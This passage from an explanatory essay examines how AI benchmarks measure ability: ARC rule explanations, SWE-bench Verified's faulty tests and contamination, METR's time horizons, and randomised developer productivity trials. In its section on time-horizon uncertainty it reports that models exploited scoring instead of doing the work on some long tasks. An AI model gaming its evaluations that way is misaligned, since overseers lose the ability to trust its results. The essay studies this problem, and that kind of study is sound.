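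The scoring could also mark correct answers wrong in the text version. Claude scored 60.2% without Python, but some of its grids had extra brackets or commas in the wrong places. When the researchers accepted these formats, its score rose to 72.5%, about the same as the human figure.

### Whether the stated rule produced the answer

A model might find the answer in some other way and then make up the rule it states. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether each rule described the grid that the model had drawn, whether or not the grid was correct. In the text version, the rule did so 98% of the time for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92% for Claude, so the rules were probably related to the answers. But they would match just as well if the model worked out the grid first and then wrote a rule to describe it. Mitchell calls stated rules only a first approximation to an explanation of how a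 model works.

A better test would change the supposed cause and see whether the answer changes with it, as Pfungst did when he moved his head on purpose. If Gemini ranks shapes by their colour codes, changing those codes should change which shapes it removes.

The researchers ran a rough version of this test on a newer model, GPT-5.2, by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as ! and &. On ARC-AGI-1, its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to 17% in one run and 13% in the other. This fits the idea that the model had been exploiting the digits, but symbols may also be harder for it to read, a complication that also arose with the altered alphabets. Even without digits, the model solved about two thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

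Even an accurate rule may describe only one attempt. The three original models each attempted 48 of the items three times, and their rules fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the items.

A system's rule is easier to identify when it is a program that the system runs. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system in which several agents write and test programs that transform the grids. It scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Anyone can read such a program and run it on new grids to see whether it captures the intended idea. But another agent then inspects the solutions and may revise the grids, so the final answer may differ from the program's output.

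In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game as a program, check its predictions against what had happened, and use it to plan. The 99% is for public games, and the researchers reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result, which tends to raise the total. Still, a program that correctly predicts what the game will do next is much better evidence that a model understands the rules than a sentence written afterwards.

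Mondorf and colleagues examined the models' internal representations instead of asking them for rules. They found that the models had similar representations for puzzles that share an operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when the puzzles look very different. The models grouped puzzles much less by the intended concepts, such as "inside and outside". This suggests that the models form abstractions, but not mainly the ones ConceptARC's designers had in mind. The findings don't show that the models use these representations to produce their answers.

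### When an unintended rule is worse

A few demonstrations always fit many rules, so a rule is not wrong just because the designer had a different one in mind. For this reason, Beger and colleagues do not count unintended rules as incorrect. We can instead ask how general the rule is, following Millière and Rathkopf.

Rules that fitted the demonstrations in an unintended way were much less reliable on new grids than the intended rules. In the published results for the text version with Python, o3's grid was correct about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. The figures were 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. This comparison is slightly biased against the unintended rules, because the designers used the intended rule to decide which answer was correct, and the models may have fallen back on unintended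 rules when a puzzle was hard.

Some unintended rules are worse regardless of what the designers intended. Gemini's ranking by colour code would change if someone renumbered the colours, even though the picture would stay the same. In another puzzle, Claude had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes and chose the one that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. This rule would have worked on all of that puzzle's test grids, but it would fail if a sparse shape lay on top.

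Other unintended rules look more like different ways of expressing the intended idea. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule checked whether the empty cells next to a coloured cell connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers classified this as a stand-in for containment, but having a path to the edge is a reasonable definition of "outside", and a programmer might well use it.

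Giving each puzzle more test grids can help separate these cases without anyone having to interpret a rule. Mondorf and colleagues made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to models with freely downloadable weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but no model solved all ten grids for as many as 24% of the puzzles. If Qwen's errors had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have solved all ten for only about 1% of the puzzles, so it probably had a reliable rule for some puzzles and not for others. The 24% may understate how often a model had the right rule, because one drawing error fails the whole puzzle. A model that always knew the rule but drew each grid correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right for only 35% of the puzzles.

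## Software benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified and METR's time horizons

A program can check code by running it, so software benchmarks don't depend on voters' preferences or on judgments about which rule a model used. They are closer than coloured grids to work that people pay for. But people still have to choose the tasks and write the tests, and they can make mistakes in both. SWE-bench Verified, which counts how many real programming problems a model can fix, was a standard measure of progress until OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete.

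### How SWE-bench Verified scores a model

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. Someone had reported a bug or asked for a feature, and a programmer had then changed the code and supplied tests for the change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what happens when a model attempts the same problem.

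1. The model receives the original report and the project's code as it stood before the change. It does not see the tests.
2. It changes the code.
3. A program runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass if the change solves the problem. The second group passed before and should still pass, which shows that the change has not broken anything else.
4. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

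The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, contained many vague problem descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the benchmark, and in August 2024 it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

In the six months before OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems, OpenAI had at least six experienced software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required one particular implementation, and in 26 they checked for something that the description did not mention. The other seven had assorted faults.

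One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution with a different function name fails. Another problem is based on a change that fixed three faults, and its tests check all three although the description covers only one.

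The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve any of them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% could gain only 2.7 more points. That could explain the slowdown even if the models themselves had not reached a limit. The true ceiling may be a little higher, because OpenAI considers some of the faulty problems extremely difficult rather than impossible.

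The engineers also did not review the model's successes, so while they could find tests that were too strict, they could miss tests lenient enough to let bad code through. There is some evidence of such lenient tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. To judge the models fairly on this, we would also need to know how often maintainers reject human-written changes that pass the same tests.

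### Solutions that models had already seen

The second problem was contamination, which means test questions or answers appearing in a model's training data. The projects are public, and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires adding a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

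OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the description, the human fix and the tests, and it got 15 turns to draw out details that the other model should not have had access to. GPT-5 could have given away answers unintentionally, as Clever Hans's questioners did, so a separate judge model checked the worst cases for hints.

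All three models had seen at least some of the problems. GPT-5.2 reproduced one human-written fix exactly after reading a short extract from the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix, including the line numbers, from the problem's ID alone.

Strict tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two faults do not cancel out. A model that has seen the human fix can reproduce the function name the tests expect, while an equally skilled model that hasn't seen it has to guess, so the faulty problems reward memory. If all 31 of GPT-5.2's surprising successes came from memory, they would account for 6.2 points of its score, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months.

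OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. This slightly overstates the evidence, since a model's ability to recite some fixes doesn't show how many points it gained from them. But the evidence is strong enough that differences of a few points can't be interpreted, which is a good reason to stop reporting them.

OpenAI changed its criterion after seeing the results, and it had a commercial interest in how models compare. But the faults are in the problems themselves, where other people can inspect them, and they affect every company's models. The research group Epoch AI also labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its benchmark page. OpenAI now recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same kind of questioning found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model could recite a complete fix.

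### Detecting contamination with new or private problems

Questioning a model can show that it has seen a problem, but a model that fails to recite the fix may still have learned something from it. A more direct check is to compare the model's scores on public problems with its scores on problems it can't have memorised, because they are unpublished or were written after its training ended.

The new problems may be harder, so the comparison needs a control. Suppose a model scores 80% on public problems and 62% on new ones. An older model, trained before either set existed, scores 50% and 42%. The older model's drop of 8 points can't come from contamination, so it suggests how much harder the new problems are. The newer model's drop is 10 points larger, and contamination is one plausible reason.

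In March 2026, METR (2026) compared models' results on public and private tasks from its test suite. About 15% of the tasks were public. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the time horizon (the length of task that a model completes about half the time) by no more than 5–10%. But Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Most of that drop came from a few AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on other tasks of this type, in which a model has to make something run faster or score higher. METR therefore suspected that the drop mainly showed how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. A gap between public and private scores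 is a reason to look for contamination, but the two sets of tasks may also test different skills.

### When the top models score alike

A benchmark can lose its value even if nobody has seen the answers. Saturation is the point at which top scores are so high that a test no longer separates systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured it for 60 text benchmarks. They compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap by its estimated margin of error:

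$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

The saturation index S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is comparatively large. For $n_{\text{eff}}$, the researchers use the square root of the number of test items, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9, which they count as very high.

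The choice of the square root greatly affects the result. Suppose the best model gets 81% on a benchmark with 500 items and the fifth-best gets 75%. With the square root, R is 0.49 and S is 0.79, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With all 500 items, R is 2.3 and S is 0.005, which falls in the lowest of the study's five categories, and the difference between the two models would be significant by the usual statistical standard.

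Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their results depended on this setting. When they used the full number of items, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% remained in the same category. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old), but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because of the formula itself, in which more items shrink the margin of error.

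Keeping the test items private made no clear difference. Only eight of the benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed an effect. But the absence of an effect would not be surprising, because a model can still get better at a task when secrecy keeps it from memorising the answers. Benchmarks compiled by experts held up better, though differences in age complicate that comparison.

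If a benchmark is valid, scores clustered near the top mean that models have mastered the task, so saturation is not always a fault. The index alone can't confirm this, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling and would also be high if five models were stuck at 30%, which the researchers call stagnation. SWE-bench Verified seems to have had a ceiling well below 100%, so its scores could level off while many problems still appeared unsolved.

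### Separating ability from other causes of a score

Statisticians can try to estimate how much of a score comes from ability. Item-response theory, which grew out of educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a correct answer are the ability a minus the difficulty d. To allow for contamination, we can add a term for questions that a model may have seen:

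$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a - d + e\,x$$

Here x is 1 if the question was public before the model's training and 0 if it was not, and e is the advantage that exposure gives. With invented numbers, if a − d is 0.5 and e is 1, a model solves 62% of new problems and 82% of equally difficult problems that were public before its training. Someone who relied on the raw score for public problems would attribute the extra 20 points to ability.

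This works like the style control on Chatbot Arena and can fail in the same way. The regression only works if some problems were new to one model but not to another. If the most able models had also seen the most problems, the regression could not separate the effect of ability on their scores from the effect of having seen the problems before.

Psychologists also test a measure by writing down what it should be related to if it is valid. They call these links between a construct, its measures and other constructs a nomological network. If SWE-bench Verified measured skill at software engineering, models with higher scores should also do better on private problems, and maintainers should accept more of their changes. Success should depend very little on remembering a project's release notes. OpenAI's findings count against this last prediction. The maintainers' 50% rejection rate doesn't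 settle the prediction about accepted changes, because testing it would require comparing models with different scores.

Both methods make the claim behind a score explicit enough to be proved wrong, but neither can fix a benchmark whose problems are unrelated to the ability it is named for, because even a careful statistical estimate would then measure something else.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

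A percentage score means little to someone who doesn't know the problems, so METR measures ability by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the time horizon, and estimated it at about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the leading models.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is four. Experts estimate the time for tasks that nobody completed or that METR could not get timed properly. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

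$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\right)}$$

Here t is the time a person needs, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by the slope β.

Suppose a model has h = 8 hours and β = 0.6. A two-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the model succeeds about 77% of the time. An 80% success rate requires log-odds of ln 4, or 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is eight hours halved 2.31 times, or about 97 minutes. The model also completes about 35% of 16-hour tasks, so it does not always fail beyond its horizon.

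An eight-hour horizon means that a model has about a 50% success rate on tasks that take people eight hours. The model usually completes the tasks it can do several times faster than people. The 50% is an average across tasks, so the model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

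METR times people who are new to the task, like freelancers or employees in their first week at a company. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster, so METR thinks its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would need at work.

Time horizons doubled about every seven months across models released from 2019 to 2025. Growth has been faster since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's more recent estimate of the doubling time as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

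### The November 2026 update

None of METR's older tasks took people more than 30 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a suite that added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

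At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. But 3.6 months (110 days) is within the confidence interval around the earlier estimate, so it is not clear evidence that growth has sped up again.

METR also included tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

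Models still made some progress. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, a year after rating every model "clearly below the bar." METR had too few tasks of this kind to estimate how fast models are improving at them.

We would expect models to improve faster on tasks whose results a program can check, because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever succeeded, which works best when a program can check the result. In its study of whether AI progress has accelerated, Epoch AI found that it had on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

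### Why the trend is more certain than the level

The time horizon depends on how long tasks take humans, which is quite uncertain. METR's analysis from March suggests that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The new tasks add to the uncertainty because most of their human times are estimates, compared with only 29% in the older suite.

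A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. In March, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, which raised the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Without those failures, a steeper curve fitted better and reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

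A later analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), started from the human times and accounted for failed human attempts and for the uncertainty in tasks with few or no successful timings. The table combines these results with METR's own.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| A different selection of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way |
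| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Correcting for random error in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Taking account of failed human attempts | 28–47% higher |
| A systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people | A factor of 2.3 either way |

An error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction would turn a 12-hour horizon into about five hours or 28. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. According to Metavert, a review of tasks longer than eight hours judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, because models had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

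The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because the trend depends on ratios between horizons. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the time between doublings stays the same. When horizons double every 3.6 months, getting their level wrong by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by only a little over four months.

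This protection disappears if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose the recorded horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If the recorded time is accurate for one-hour tasks but 16-hour tasks really take only eight hours, the horizon has doubled three times, or once every 5.3 months.

Errors of this kind could plausibly go in either direction. METR thinks the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, because the most extreme values in noisy data usually are. But if the people who completed the hardest tasks were unusually skilled, those times are too short, and true growth is faster than it looks. ErnestScribbler could not test for the second error and asked METR for the data.

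### Whether equal steps on the chart mean equal gains

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 older tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used item-response theory and replaced the straight-line relation with a flexible curve shared by all the models.

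The statisticians found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their models predicted results on held-back tasks better than the straight-line version did on all 12 of their scoring measures.

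The correction mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, which have horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The statisticians did not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without using human time, and rescaled it to match METR's chart, the trend was almost identical to METR's original.

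This agreement also shows that whether progress looks exponential depends on the units. On the ability scale, models have improved by roughly equal steps over time. These steps become doublings when converted into human hours, because each equal step in difficulty multiplies the human time by a constant. Both descriptions fit the same results. Hours are easier to understand, but they make recent gains look larger than earlier ones.

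Nguyen and Fithian also warn that another flat stretch might appear among longer tasks. If 40-hour and 100-hour tasks were equally hard for AI, a small improvement could take a model through the whole range, and the chart would show a leap. We can't tell from the current tasks whether this will happen.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

The two statisticians assumed that METR's tasks are representative of software work, which many critics deny. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR rejects that inference. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score them. Real work more often depends on earlier conversations, other people and unwritten standards. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when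 a person judges the whole result.

Tests on real work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks and that none met the standard it expects of employees. This is good evidence that high benchmark scores don't guarantee useful work. It is weaker evidence about progress, because when every model fails, a pass mark doesn't show how close each one came.

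In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine and six hours.

METR had not measured those longer horizons. Naam calculated them from the models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection the essay discusses. If 15% of tasks of every length were impossible, the invented model with an eight-hour horizon would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would drop from 97 minutes to about 20, with no change in its ability.

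Naam also found that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart would predict. A constant share of impossible tasks can't explain this, because it would shorten the horizon by the same factor in both months and leave its growth unchanged. The slower growth therefore casts doubt on the chart's trend as well as its level, at least for work outside METR's test suite.

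But these are only four months of data from one company, and its employees may have given the models harder tasks as the models improved. The robustness checks can't settle whether messier work follows the trend either, because they were reanalyses of METR's own tasks. They show only that the trend is solid on those tasks.

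## AI at work: felt speed and measured speed

METR's time horizons describe what models can do on their own, but many programmers use AI to help with work they do themselves. In 2025, METR ran a trial that compared how much time developers thought AI saved them with how long their tasks took.

### A coin flip for every task

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. The developers used AI tools available from February to June 2025. METR paid them $150 an hour.

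1. The developer chose a real job that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split it up if it would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long the task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Those who could were free to use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
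4. The developer did the task, usually while recording the screen, submitted the code for review, made any changes that reviewers wanted, and reported the total time.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

| | Change in task time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
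| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

A task that takes an hour without AI would take 48 minutes with it by the developers' estimate, but about 71 minutes by the measured effect. The developers misjudged the difference AI made even though they were reasonably good at judging tasks in general. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without.

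Using the tools barely corrected the developers' mistake, since their estimate of the time saved fell only from 24% to 20%. One likely reason is that a developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long the same task would have taken without it. Some developers also said that the work took less effort with AI, which they may have mistaken for working faster.

### What the coin flip rules out

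A survey would have found a 20% gain. Even a survey that recorded accurate times could mislead, because developers normally choose when to use AI. If they use it on the tasks that suit it best, the gain on those tasks will overstate the gain on a typical one. If the keenest users are also the fastest programmers, some of the difference between them and their colleagues will come from skill rather than AI. In METR's trial, the coin flip determined which tasks allowed AI, and each developer could get tasks of both kinds, so neither bias applies.

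Chance can still produce uneven groups. The tasks with AI allowed were slightly longer, judging by the forecasts developers made before the coin flip. The raw difference in average time was 34%, and it fell to 19% when Becker and colleagues adjusted for those forecasts.

Fixing the tasks in advance also avoids misleading measures of output. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so a study that counted lines might have reported a large gain. A study that counted finished tasks could also overstate the gain if AI led people to divide their work into smaller tasks.

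Even with the coin flip, developers knew whether they were using AI. Some said the experiment made them use it more than usual, but these developers were slowed down about as much as the others. Participants reported their own times, but that is much easier than guessing how long a task would have taken under other conditions, and METR could check the times against screen recordings.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

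METR had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a change for several of these projects, but left out documentation or tests. A model can therefore do much of a task and still slow an expert down, if the expert has to bring its work up to the project's standard.

The METR result also applied to developers who already knew their projects well. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three company trials covering 4,867 developers, in which a random subset got access to a tool that suggests code completions. Those with access completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Less experienced developers gained more, which fits METR's finding that AI adds less when developers know a project deeply.

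### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| | Change in task time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

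Both estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR also considered the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

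In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, so using it on all ten would cut the total from 50 hours to 37, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, the trial includes only the other eight, and the measured saving is 10%. The coin flip cannot correct this because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

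Other problems probably added to the bias. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers got less in return for giving up AI. Some were less likely to finish a task when the coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR thought the real speedup had probably grown since early 2025, based on its conversations with developers and the direction of these biases. The refusals are weaker evidence than they may seem, because developers in the first trial also thought AI was saving them time when it was not, and people may refuse to give up a tool that makes work more pleasant. But the estimate for returning developers had moved from a slowdown to a speedup even though the most promising tasks were missing. The 19% slowdown was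 measured in a small group of experts using the tools of early 2025, so it can't be assumed to hold for the tools of late 2026.

### Self-reported speed and value

As trials became harder to run, METR also tried a more careful survey. It asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, how much AI had changed their work, and published the results in May 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Questions about the value of the work produced lower medians of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

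Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to do 40 hours' worth of analysis in 30 hours. She spends the other ten hours of her week building an interactive dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand. She has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, so she is three times as fast. Without AI, she would have skipped the dashboard and spent the whole week on the same analysis. If the dashboard is worth a tenth as much as the analysis, the value of her week has risen by only 10%.

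Respondents also recalled a median value gain of 1.3 times for March 2025. That month fell within the period of METR's first trial, in which developers were slower with AI. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the groups had different jobs and one result concerns value while the other concerns speed. Still, the trial is a good reason to doubt people's memories of how much AI was helping them at the time.

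METR examined seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public results of the work in two cases, and was confident that both people had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have made them too cautious.

The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. The answers to different questions were broadly consistent, but that does not show they were accurate, because someone who wrongly believes that AI has doubled the value of their work will probably say so however the question is worded.

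Self-reports can also lead people to underestimate AI. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of how Anthropic staff used the model. METR reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because of its framing, small sample and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. The survey in the model's system card, a document describing its abilities and risks, had fewer than 20 respondents. If the risk report used the same survey, that answer made up more than 5% of the total.

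METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. But it said it would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence.

### Twice as many code changes at one company

Researchers can use company records to measure productivity without asking people how productive they feel. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The measure was how many pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review) each engineer got accepted. The records cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

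The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of this increase, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. With this more cautious method, they estimated that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, so it could have come from AI tools shared across the company or from something else.

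The 1.46 is also uncertain, because developers decided for themselves when to start using AI and how much to use it. Most of the estimated gain came from accumulated use, and productive developers may use AI more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but these developers also chose how much to use AI.

People can meet a public target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the records suggest that these developers did not. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Output rose when individual developers started using AI and changed little when the company announced the target. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

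The larger pull requests are weaker evidence of useful work than they look. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more lines with AI even when they took longer to finish, so some of the extra lines could be padding. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. So some faults that a careful reviewer would have caught may take longer to appear.

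Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's finding that AI did little to help experts working on large, mature projects.

### Why more code produced few extra releases

Users benefit from new code only when it becomes part of software they can run. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to see how much of the gain in writing code led to more released software. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, before private use of AI had spread so widely. The table shows the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently.

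| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180% rise in commits therefore went with only a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks. People still have to review changes, fit them together and decide when a product is ready, and faster coding does not speed up these steps by itself. The researchers describe each stage with a standard economic formula for combining two inputs. If we give the inputs equal weight for illustration, it is

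$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

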